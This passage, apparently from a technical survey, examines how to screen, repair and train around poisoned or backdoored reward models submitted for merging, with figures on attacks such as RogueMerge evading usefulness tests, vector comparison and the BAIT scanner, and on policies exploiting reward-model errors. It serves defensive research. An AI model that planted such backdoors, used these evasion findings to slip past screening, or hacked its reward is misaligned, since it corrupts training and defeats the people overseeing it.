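| What discourages lying | A false report rarely changes the median | The liar pays for the harm to others |
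| Main assumptions | Linear rewards and independent features | Groups can pay, and value the policy in money |
| Remaining gain from lying | Shrinks with more comparisons | None, apart from measurement error |
| Extra cost | Accuracy, especially with few contributors | One training run per group |

Neither method would keep the investment seller's preference out. The seller wants the assistant to recommend its product, so even an honest report contains that bias. A strategyproof median prevents the seller from gaining much by exaggerating, but still includes its report as one of several. Payments could even let the seller buy the recommendations, if they are worth more to it than the harm that the other groups report. Sun and colleagues normalise every reward model, which limits what a group of a given size can claim, but users outside the contributing groups have no influence on the price.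 The guarantee covers only groups acting alone, so it doesn't rule out a profitable agreement between two of them. An attacker who has a political aim or wants to do damage may also be willing to pay.

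## Screening contributions and repairing the merged model

Screening is meant to keep the investment seller's model out of the merge, which neither robust rules nor payments do. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, since a submission that fails one doesn't need the more demanding ones.

### Origin and identity

Zhang, He and colleagues point out that people who merge language models usually choose them for their usefulness and rarely verify where they came from. Someone merging reward models can easily do better by recording who trained each model, from which base and on what data, and by confirming that the contributors are separate parties. These checks matter most against the split backdoor, although, as noted earlier, they don't reveal a contributor's motives.

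Keeping the exact base model secret provides little protection, even though attackers prepare their models against a particular base. In one RogueMerge test, the attacker worked from the original Llama 3 8B while the honest contributors fine-tuned a version that had gone through further pre-training. Backdoor success fell from 99.3% to 84.3%, and jailbreaking success didn't fall.

### Retraining from the contributor's data

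If contributors will share their preference pairs, whoever merges the reward models should also train them. This rules out every attack that depends on contributors editing weights, such as enlarging a backdoor or preparing it for a merge. It doesn't remove poisoned labels, and poisoning a few per cent of the labels can be enough to corrupt a reward model.

Retraining reward models takes a manageable amount of computation. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) report about four hours on eight A100 processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, so retraining five would take about 160 processor-hours.

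*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes filtering data on the contributor's own device when the data can't be shared. A small classifier checks each prompt, and if one is unsafe, the software makes a refusal the preferred answer and the original answer the rejected one. The method is meant for honest contributors who don't know that their data contain toxic text. A dishonest contributor can switch the filter off, and even if it stays on, it wouldn't flag a product recommendation.

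### Accuracy on held-out pairs

A test on held-out pairs catches broken models and careless attacks. In the RogueMerge experiments, an honest model fine-tuned to follow instructions reached 226% of the base model's score on that task. The model backdoored with LoBAM reached 71%, the one with Merge Hijacking 162% and the one with RogueMerge 232%. Someone who knew roughly what an honest model should score would reject the LoBAM model, have doubts about the Merge Hijacking model and accept the RogueMerge model.

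Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models passed this test too. Accuracy is also a poor measure of weaknesses that nobody planted. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models, one far more resistant than the other to low-quality answers that fool the scorer. But their overall RewardBench scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, and the more resistant model did slightly worse on the safety part.

### Comparing task vectors

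Whoever merges the models can use the submitted weights to measure each task vector's length and its cosine similarity to the others. These measurements will expose a task vector that has been crudely scaled up, or two nearly identical models submitted under different names.

Comparing the contributed vectors didn't expose RogueMerge. Zhang, He and colleagues computed each vector's average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from the others. For the jailbreaking attack, the malicious vector's distance was 0.9634, within the honest vectors' range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. The malicious and honest vectors didn't form separate clusters either. Their silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.02.

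These contributors had trained for different tasks, so all the vectors were nearly at right angles to each other and a malicious one would hardly stand out. Models fine-tuned for the same task are more alike. *Backdoor Vectors* reports similarities of 0.54 to 0.56 for image classifiers, but Krum's proof would need 0.95.

Even then a backdoor can be hard to see. Suppose honest vectors have a similarity of $s$, and the attacker takes an honest vector and adds a backdoor component at right angles to all of them, with length $\rho$ relative to the honest part. The attacker's similarity to the others becomes

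$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

With $s = 0.55$ and $\rho = 0.3$, it drops only to 0.53. Honest contributors with unusual preferences could easily differ by more than that.

### Changing one feature at a time

A paired test changes one thing about an answer and compares the scores of the original and changed versions. It suits reward models particularly well because they return a number, and whoever is merging them can say in advance which way that number should move.

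Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply this idea to reward models and to models that rank search results. In one test they make 100 versions of the better of two answers, each with an unrelated sentence inserted at the start, middle or end. Any increase in the score counts as a failure, since the added sentence can't improve the answer. In other tests they keep making small edits to the worse answer until it outscores the better one or they reach 512 steps. They warn that a shorter search can make a model look much more robust than it is.

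To look for the investment seller's bias, the merger would add a recommendation of the product to many answers $y$, giving versions $y^{+}$, and compute for each contributor $k$

$$d_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_k(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_k(x_i, y_i)\big]$$

Each contributor's value is best compared with the other contributors' values, because honest models may also score recommendations higher or lower. If the effect has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.1. A bonus of 0.5, which doubled the recommendation rate from 20% to 40% in the earlier calculation, would then be five standard errors. A bonus of 0.1 would raise the rate only to about 23%, and detecting it at four standard errors would take 1,600 pairs.

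Whoever merges the models has to think of a brand before testing for it, and testing a long list of brands produces false alarms. Among 1,000 brands that nobody is promoting, about 23 would exceed two standard errors by chance. At four standard errors the expected number is 0.03, so a stricter threshold and more pairs solve the problem of false alarms.

Attackers can adapt to probing by hiding the planted behaviour behind a trigger.

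### Searching for over-scored answers

Bukharin and colleagues automate the search for features that the merger hasn't thought of. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that one reward model overrates. It needs a second reward model for comparison. With $r_1$ as the model under test, $r_2$ as the second opinion and $T(x)$ as the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt, the searching model earns

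$$\begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is large enough that the lower line is always the worse outcome. The searching model therefore has to write answers that $r_1$ scores above average, and it does best when $r_2$ gives those answers low scores. Setting $\lambda$ above 1 steers it towards answers that are actually bad, rather than good ones that $r_1$ scores higher than $r_2$ does.

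Bukharin and colleagues tried this on three leading public reward models and had people judge 50 of the resulting comparisons for each. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model preferred the worse answer in 100% of cases, Nemotron 70B in 83% and Nemotron 340B in 79%. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Nemotron 70B tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B overrated answers without punctuation.

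The search found failures in these models even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody had poisoned them, so a similar search will probably find something in every submission. Whether a failure is suspicious depends on the kind of answer the model overrates. Overrating answers with missing punctuation is an ordinary flaw, but if the overrated answers keep recommending one company's fund, whoever is merging the models has good reason to investigate. People should check the results themselves, since a language model used as a judge may misjudge the same answers. For Nemotron 70B, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the failures, while human judges confirmed 83%.

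Whoever merges the models can already check each contributor's scores against the median of the others' scores, but should act only on large gaps. In a simulation where Bukharin and colleagues knew the true quality of each answer, the gap between two reward models' scores had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for answers from the search (−0.70).

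The search can miss poison if all the reward models overrate the same answer, because there is then no gap between their scores. It will also miss any trigger that has to appear in the user's prompt, because Adv-RM varies only the answers. Each search takes about 192 processor-hours, so testing five submissions would take about 960, more than four times what Bukharin and colleagues needed for an ordinary run of reward-model and policy training.

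### Reconstructing a trigger

Scanners for backdoored models try to recover the trigger, or the output it produces, without knowing either. Text triggers are hard to recover because there are so many candidates. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) also describes how some words legitimately affect a model's output. A review containing "magnificent" is probably positive, so a scanner must exclude such words to avoid reporting backdoors that don't exist.

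*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT, a scanner that searches a language model for the planted output instead of the trigger. BAIT treats each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of the planted output and appends it to a range of harmless prompts. When the token is the correct one, a backdoored model tends to continue with the same text every time, even without the trigger, whereas its continuations of ordinary tokens vary with the prompt.

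*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that the scanner BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models with six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier scanners. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Users set a threshold to decide which models to flag, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses 0.9.

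BAIT gave RogueMerge's planted output a score of 0.38, below the threshold of 0.85 that Zhang, He and colleagues used. They think training under simulated merges weakened the signal BAIT relies on. Another scanner, GenLLMGuard, didn't have the real trigger among its 20 best guesses. BAIT can also miss backdoors whose outputs vary, as in *bi-GRPO* (2025), or whose trigger isn't text, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026).

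BAIT can't scan reward models because they don't generate text. Whoever merges the models would instead have to search for short inputs that raise the score on many unrelated prompts. Tamber and colleagues run a related search that uses the model's gradients to choose replacement words, but they do this to measure robustness rather than to look for planted triggers.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | What researchers have tried it on |
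|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and identity | One party behind several submissions | A genuine company with bad intentions | No model tests needed |
| Retraining from data | Tampering with weights | Poisoned labels | Reward models trained on poisoned labels kept the poison |
| Held-out accuracy | Broken models, careless attacks | Backdoors and small biases | Poisoned reward models, text generators |
| Task-vector comparison | Enlarged or duplicated models | Attacks of ordinary size and direction | Text generators, image classifiers |
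| Paired tests | A bias towards a feature the merger tests | Untested features, unknown triggers | Reward models, with manipulated answers |
| Adv-RM's search | Unexpected features that one model overrates | Errors that all models share, triggers in prompts | Ordinary reward models |
| Trigger reconstruction | Backdoors with one fixed output | Varied outputs, prepared attacks | Text generators |

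The checks that suit reward models best are thus the ones that nobody seems to have tried on deliberately poisoned reward models.

### How much a flag tells the merger

Suppose a public call brings in 200 submissions, of which 4 are poisoned. A detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average it flags 3.6 poisoned submissions and 9.8 honest ones, so the chance that a flagged submission is poisoned is

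$$\frac{0.9 \times 4}{0.9 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 196} = \frac{3.6}{13.4} \approx 27\%$$

Nearly three out of four contributions the detector flags would be clean. It also has to catch all four poisoned ones, and if it has an independent 90% chance of catching each, the chance that it misses at least one is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

Adding another detector with the same error rates helps with one of these problems and aggravates the other:

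| The merger rejects a submission if | Rejected submissions that are poisoned | Honest submissions lost | Chance that poison gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector flags it | 27% | 10 | 34% |
| Both of two detectors flag it | 87% | 0.5 | 57% |
| Either of two detectors flags it | 17% | 19 | 4% |

With 200 submissions, losing 19 honest ones is tolerable, and whoever merges the models should probably reject any submission that either detector flags. That rule is too strict for five submissions. Even a single detector would wrongly flag at least one of five honest contributors 23% of the time, and that contributor may well be the specialist whose preferences differ from everyone else's. With so few submissions, a flag should lead to a closer look and a conversation with the contributor.

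The 4% in the last row assumes that the detectors fail independently, which is optimistic because RogueMerge got past the usefulness test, the vector comparison and BAIT. The 90% is doubtful too, since developers measure such rates on attacks they already know. If even one of the four attackers has prepared for the merger's detectors, poison will almost certainly get through.

### Backdoors that no test can find

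Better detectors won't catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test can distinguish some backdoored models from honestly trained ones.

One of their constructions works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the input contains a valid signature, the altered model gives the attacker's output. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Anyone who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, and cryptographers assume nobody can do this in a reasonable time. The proof covers testers who see only inputs and outputs. An engineer who examines the model's architecture would notice the signature check (The Next Web, 2022).

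The other construction is undetectable even to someone who can fully inspect the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to certain learning methods that compute random features of the input and learn how to combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof that this tampering is undetectable also rests on standard cryptographic assumptions.

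The result on input-output testing means that when contributors keep their models and return only scores, no amount of querying can establish that those models are clean. A merger who has the weights of an ordinary transformer with a standard architecture is better off, because the signature check would be visible in the weights and the other proof covers different learning methods. Neither theorem implies that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. The title of a more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), makes the same distinction between poisoning and cryptographic backdoors.

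Retraining also defeats the tampering with random numbers, provided the party merging the models generates its own numbers. The same is true when contributors train only the last layer, as described earlier, because the merging party then supplies the features.

A signature trigger would also be awkward to use against a policy. The policy can't forge a signature, so it will never write an answer that activates the backdoor. As with other rare triggers, the attacker would have to supply some of the training prompts.

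### Cleaning a suspicious contribution

Someone merging models who can't tell which submission is poisoned could treat all of them. Zhang, He and colleagues tested several treatments on RogueMerge. In the table, usefulness is the merged model's average performance on ordinary tasks as a percentage of the base model's. A merge without an attacker scores 123%.

| Treatment | Backdoor success | Usefulness | Jailbreaking success | Usefulness |
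|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 132% | 69.8% | 128% |
| Norm clipping, loose | 80% | 130% | 46.5% | 117% |
| Norm clipping, medium | 40.5% | 123% | 40.3% | 115% |
| Norm clipping, tight | 0% | 112% | 29.5% | 114% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.3% | 132% | 58.3% | 128% |
| Distillation | 59.8% | 130% | 65.5% | 126% |

Norm clipping, which shortens long task vectors, removed the backdoor only at the tightest setting, where usefulness fell by 20 points. Part of that loss was usefulness the malicious model had added, since the poisoned merge was more useful than a clean one. With medium clipping, usefulness matched the clean merge's 123%, but the backdoor still worked 40.5% of the time.

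Fine-tuning the malicious model on clean data before the merge barely affected the backdoor, and more passes over the data didn't help. Distillation with a smaller trusted model as the teacher cut the backdoor's success by about 40 percentage points but did little against jailbreaking. Pruning, which removes the weights most involved in the bad behaviour, lowered jailbreaking success only to 63%, even though the researchers gave the defender examples of the attack. It worked better against an attack that extracts hidden instructions, cutting success from 78% to 37%.

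### Repairing the merged model

Two methods treat the model after the merge, and neither needs to know who the attacker is. *Backdoor Vectors* proposes subtraction. The merger plants a simple backdoor of its own, such as a white square in the corner of an image, and trains a clean model for comparison. The difference between their weights is a backdoor vector, and the merger subtracts a multiple of it from the merged model:

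$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{own backdoor}} - \theta_{\text{own clean}})$$

Removing the defender's own backdoor can also weaken an attacker's. According to the paper, this is because strong attacks on merged models exploit weaknesses already present in the shared base model, so their vectors resemble each other. The similarity between vectors from BadMerging and from a much simpler attack was 0.50 to 0.67. The defender can train on any labelled dataset, and the training needs only modest computation.

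Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, train an additional model as an antidote. Their method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), needs a set of clean labelled examples, which in their tests was 10,000 ordinary photographs. It first splits the merged model's internal features into those that determine the correct class and the rest. It then learns a change to the images that strongly disturbs the rest while leaving the class features alone. This change stands in for the unknown trigger. The antidote model learns to classify the disturbed images correctly, and the merger mixes it in:

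$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{antidote}}$$

Training only the antidote wouldn't guarantee that the mixture behaves well, so Zhu and colleagues train against the disturbance at many mixing proportions. They can do this without building each mixture because mixing the weights of two models from the same base tends to give nearly the same features as mixing their features directly.

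| Repair and test | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, ten models for one task (CIFAR100) | 27.3% → 11.1% | 89.7% → 89.1% |
| Subtraction, ten models for one task (ImageNet100) | 84.0% → 50.7% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
| Subtraction, the same with a strengthened attack | 99.9% → 99.1% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
| Subtraction, six models for six tasks | 98.4% → 64.2% | 63.6% → 42.9% |
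| LFPM, six models for six tasks | 98.4% → 0.5% | 63.6% → 58.7% |
| LFPM, the same with LoBAM as the attack | 86.1% → 3.8% | 58.4% → 54.5% |
| LFPM, against an attacker who knows the method | 100.0% → 2.4% | 62.7% → 57.1% |

Subtraction takes little compute but is a weak defense. It roughly halved the success of an ordinary BadMerging attack and did almost nothing against the strengthened version, which combines several backdoors into one vector. *Backdoor Vectors* presents subtraction as a simple baseline. It also lowered the model's accuracy, by less than one point in that paper but by a third in Zhu and colleagues' tests, probably because they merged models for different tasks.

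LFPM did much better, including against an attack designed to defeat it, though the same group designed both LFPM and the attack. Accuracy fell by five points on average, but the loss varied widely by task. Accuracy didn't change on everyday objects, but it fell from 62% to 46% on satellite images and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs. A merged reward model might lose a specialist's knowledge in the same way.

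All of these results come from image classifiers and would be difficult to carry over to reward models, especially for a biased preference. LFPM protects the features that determine the right answer and suppresses the others. But whether an answer recommends a product is a meaningful feature, and there may be good reasons for a reward model to use it. The seller's fault is how much weight it gives this feature, and separating meaningful features from meaningless ones doesn't correct that.

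Further training on targeted examples seems more promising, and researchers have at least tried it on reward models. Bukharin and colleagues searched for answers that the reward model scored too highly, paired each with an ordinary answer marked as better, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data. After two rounds of searching and retraining from scratch, the search no longer succeeded. Policies could then train for up to three times as many steps before they began to exploit the reward model. The process took 672 processor-hours instead of 224. Adding many more pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

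Such training tends to fix only the weakness it targets. Tamber and colleagues found that reward models trained against one kind of manipulation often remained vulnerable to others, and that combining several kinds of training worked better. A merger who finds the seller's bonus with a paired test could build training pairs from the same answers, but couldn't be sure that training on them would also remove a bonus for another product. If the merger has kept the scores separate, it's simpler to leave the seller's model out.

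## Training on the merged reward model so that missed poison does less harm

Some poison will get past screening, especially if the attacker prepared for it. During policy training, whoever merges the models can still limit how far the policy follows the merged score, combine the scores more cautiously, and watch for signs that one contributor is steering the result.

### A stronger drift penalty

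One contributor's bonus $b$ multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{b/(M\beta)}$. Doubling the drift penalty $\beta$ halves this exponent, but it also halves the exponent for every honest preference. The table shows the effect on three behaviours when five contributors' scores are averaged and training reaches its optimum.

| Behaviour | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
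| Recommendation that starts at 0.1%, bonus of 5 from one contributor | 95.7% | 12.9% | 1.2% |
| Recommendation that starts at 20%, bonus of 0.5 from one contributor | 40% | 29% | 24% |
| Better answer that starts at 50%, scored 0.2 higher by all five | 88% | 73% | 62% |

The penalty suppresses the rare recommendation most, because the policy would have to shift a lot to make it common. For the same reason, it suppresses any good behaviour that the starting policy rarely shows. Ramé and colleagues also warn that the penalty can keep the policy from learning enough.

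Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in performance in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization (another name for reward hacking) required a penalty of 0.2, and the policy ended up noticeably worse than with a weaker penalty. With five reward models combined cautiously, a penalty of 0.01 was enough.

### A cap on the merged score

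The merger can also confine the merged scores for each prompt to a range of width $w$. Training then can't change the odds between any two answers by more than a factor of

$$e^{w/\beta}$$

With $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is 148, so a recommendation that starts at 0.1% can't rise above 13%, however large a bonus the attacker gives it. The range needs a floor as well as a cap, since an attacker can also promote its answer by lowering the scores of the alternatives. Both limits should apply to each score minus the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Otherwise, all the answers to a prompt with a large offset could score above the cap and be clipped to the same value.

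The main drawback of capping the reward is that the policy can't learn to prefer an excellent answer over a good one if both reach the cap. A tight range therefore suits someone merging reward models who cares more about avoiding bad answers than about getting the best ones. It also doesn't remove small bonuses that stay within the range.

### Conservative combination

Coste and colleagues compared the plain mean with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score that any model gives, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance between models from the mean:

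$$r_{\min}(x,y) = \min_k r_k(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{var}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_k \big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If the reward is the lowest score from any of the models, an answer earns a high reward only when every model scores it highly. The variance penalty lowers an answer's reward when the models' scores differ.

Against a lone bonus the second rule sets a real limit. If the honest models agree on an answer and one contributor adds $b$, the mean rises by $b/M$, but the penalty grows with $b^2$. The most the attacker can gain is

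$$\frac{1}{4\lambda(M-1)}$$

This comes to 0.125 for five models and $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting that worked best for Coste and colleagues. A bonus above 2.5 lowers the answer's merged score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gain of 0.125 raises the probability of a recommendation from 0.1% to only 0.35%, but from 20% to 47%.

Coste and colleagues swapped 25% of the preference labels at random and trained five reward models on the result. They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, quality eventually fell if they scored answers by the plain mean, but not if they used either cautious rule. In PPO training, the cautious rules also needed the small drift penalty to prevent this decline.

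Later comparisons are less encouraging:

- Eisenstein and colleagues found the lowest score generally inferior to the other rules they tried, including the plain mean.
- Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained policies with PPO and compared their answers with GPT-4o's. The best win rate was 49.1% with one reward model, 47.0% with the mean of five, 50.3% with the lowest score and 47.8% with the variance penalty. Combining models delayed the decline, from step 640 to step 896, without raising the peak much.
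- Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The lowest score and a penalty for disagreement each picked 13 correct answers, and the mean picked 12.

None of these experiments included an attacker. The models in each ensemble learned from honest data, sometimes with random noise, and differed by chance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models brings the result closer to the true reward, but it assumes that the models are draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. That assumption fails if a contributor chooses its model to mislead.

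### How one contributor can veto good answers

Merging rules that discount high scores give low scores more influence on the result. The next table shows how far one contributor in five can move an answer's merged score when the other four give it the same score. The penalties are the variance with $\lambda = 0.5$ and one standard deviation, which Eisenstein and colleagues used.

| Rule | Adds 1 | Adds 5 | Takes away 1 | Takes away 5 |
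|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.20 | +1.0 | −0.20 | −1.0 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −5.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | +0.12 | −1.0 | −0.28 | −3.0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.20 | −1.0 | −0.60 | −3.0 |
| Second-lowest score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As noted earlier, an attacker can get around the lowest-score rule by pushing down every answer except its own. Standardising the scores doesn't prevent this. Suppose the merger standardises each model's scores over 16 candidate answers and then takes the lowest score for each answer. The investment seller's model gives a high score to the one answer that recommends its product and the same low score to the other 15. After standardisation, those 15 each get −0.26 from that model, which doesn't look extreme. But an excellent answer that all four honest models score at 1.0 then has a merged score of −0.26, while the recommendation,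 which they score as average, gets 0 and ranks above every other candidate.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains the policy for whichever group it serves worst. Their example repeats the earlier one with two contributors, except that answer B is now worth 0.375 to the second contributor instead of 0. A still wins if both report honestly, and the same lie still makes B win, but the second contributor now loses only 0.125.

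Using the second-lowest score keeps some of the caution of using the lowest, but no single contributor can veto an answer. With one attacker among five contributors, the second-lowest score always lies between the lowest and second-lowest honest scores. For $f$ attackers, the merger would use the score in position $f+1$ from the bottom. This also prevents a lone honest specialist from vetoing a dangerous answer, so the merger may want to give a veto to a safety model of its own.

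### A trusted reward model kept out of training

A reward model that the merger trusts may be more useful as a control than as part of the merge. The merger samples answers from the policy at intervals and scores them with both models, but trains only on the merged one. If the merged score rises while the control's score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting something that the control doesn't reward. Ramé and colleagues used a control reward in this way to see when their policies began to deteriorate.

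The contributed models can't do this job for each other, because comparing them doesn't reveal an error that they share. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof. Write each model's score as the true quality $q$ plus an error $e_k$. Then for any quantity $h$ that varies between answers,

$$r_k = q + e_k = (q + h) + (e_k - h)$$

The scores are the same whether the true quality is $q$ or $q+h$, so no method that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. Shared errors also seem common. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

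Policies learn to exploit errors that the merged reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the average of five reward models, and the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a more serious failure, in which the combined score from several evaluators kept rising while the policy's accuracy on grade-school maths fell. An attacker could probably use such a weakness, because adding reward for something the honest models already overrate creates little disagreement between them and the poisoned model.

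The control should differ from the contributions in both its base model and its training data. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data, and again with a general language model not trained on those data. Some of the deterioration showed up only in the second evaluation. Afrin and Shihab show that a control's own mistakes look exactly like errors shared by all the contributors. They suggest using two controls that work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a separate reward model. But on open-ended prompts, their two learned controls ranked answers in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.21.

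A control also can't reveal changes that don't affect its score. If it scores answers the same with and without the seller's product, its score will stay level while recommendations for the product spread. A merger who repeatedly chooses the checkpoint that the control scores highest is also starting to train on the control.

### Leaving out one contributor at a time

If the merged score has risen during training, the merger can find out whose model accounts for the rise. It builds $M$ merged models, each without one contributor, and has them score the policy's answers from before and after training on the same $n$ prompts. For averaged scores, the gain without contributor $k$ is

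$$G_{-k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\bar r_{-k}(x_i, y_i^{\text{after}}) - \bar r_{-k}(x_i, y_i^{\text{before}})\big], \qquad \bar r_{-k} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r_j$$

The test has to use the answers that the policy has moved towards, because a poisoned reward model may agree with the other reward models everywhere else. The test requires some extra scoring but no further training.

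The table below shows two cases in which the merged score of all five models rises by 1.20 during training. In one, E is the only attacker, and in the other, D and E collude and split the bonus.

| Contributor | Its own gain, E alone | Gain without it | Its own gain, D and E together | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.35 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.45 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
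| D | 0.50 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.99 |
| E | 3.60 | 0.60 | 2.05 | 0.99 |

When E acts alone, leaving it out halves the gain, and leaving out anyone else raises it slightly. When D and E collude, leaving out either one lowers the gain only to 0.99, because the other still supplies its half of the bonus. This figure is about as far below B's as B's is below C's, so neither colluder clearly stands out from the honest contributors.

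Leaving out two contributors at a time would expose D and E, because the gain is 0.63 without them and at least 0.95 without any other pair. There are 10 pairs to check among five contributors and 45 among ten. Two honest pharmacists who share a view that nobody else holds would produce the same pattern, so a low gain is a reason to read the answers that the omitted models scored highly before accusing anyone.

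When scores are averaged, the test gives no more information than each model's own gain. It is more useful when weights are averaged, because the merged model can then behave unlike any of the submitted models. If a backdoor is split between two submissions, removing either one disables it, so both should stand out, provided that the prompts and answers activate the backdoor. But if two colluders each submit a complete backdoor, either copy may be enough to keep it working, in which case removing only one changes nothing.

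Nobody seems to have tried this test on poisoned reward models. The closest evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who chose answers with one reward model and scored them with others. Models with different pre-training rated those answers much lower than the first model did, while models that shared its pre-training still overrated them. The test should therefore work best when contributors start from different base models, but the weights of such models can't be averaged.

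### Checking the trained policy

The merger should also test the policy itself before full training. A short training run, or using the merged reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many answers, shows which behaviors the scores favor. The merger can then count brand names, links, refusals by topic and similar features in answers from before and after the run or selection, and have people read examples of whatever increased most.

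Changes in common behaviours are easier to detect than changes in rare ones. With 200 answers from each policy, a rise in recommendations from 20% to 40% is more than four standard errors. A rise from 0.1% to 0.35% takes about 11,500 answers from each policy to reach the same threshold. Some of the prompts should contain possible natural triggers, such as angry users or particular dates, though the test will still miss a backdoor triggered by a secret string.

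### Withdrawing a poisoned contribution

If the merger finds poison, it has to remove the contribution, merge the rest and retrain the policy. With separate scores, removal just means no longer running one model. With a plain average of weights, the merger can work out the new model from the old one and the withdrawn submission:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{M\,\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_k}{M-1}$$

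Other rules, such as the median, require all the original submissions. In federated training, subtraction doesn't work because the other contributors trained on merged models that already contained the poison. Whoever merges the models has to go back to the round before the attacker joined.

Restarting from the last checkpoint before the merger used the contribution doesn't depend on undoing what the policy learned, whereas continuing to train the current policy with the cleaned reward model does. If the honest models are neutral about the product, only the drift penalty reduces the policy's recommendations of it, and that may take a long time. If the merger has since updated the reference model to a poisoned checkpoint, the penalty preserves those recommendations. A backdoor won't be corrected unless its trigger appears in the new training. Clean training does sometimes help, and Sanderson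 and colleagues used it to nearly eliminate a backdoor from instruction tuning.

This is possible only if the merger has kept the right records:

- every submission as received, with a cryptographic hash, its contributor and its base model
- the merging rule, coefficients and scaling constants for each version of the merged model
- policy checkpoints, the reference model, and the prompts used between checkpoints
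- each contributor's scores on a sample of the policy's answers, if the merger kept the models separate
- a list of anything else made with the merged model, such as preference labels or selected training examples

If the merged reward model labelled data used to train another reward model, the poison may have spread to that model too, and withdrawing the original contribution from the merge won't remove it there.

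### When correcting one bias creates another

Whoever merges the models might keep a contribution rather than withdraw it, and subtract a penalty for the planted preference. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this kind of correction can push the policy towards a different fault.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a public reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. To counter the usual tendency towards long answers, they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, and ran each four times.

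| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but made the policy more confident and less accurate. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so someone who checked only that and the length would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage. One likely reason is that shorter answers leave less room to express doubt, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway.

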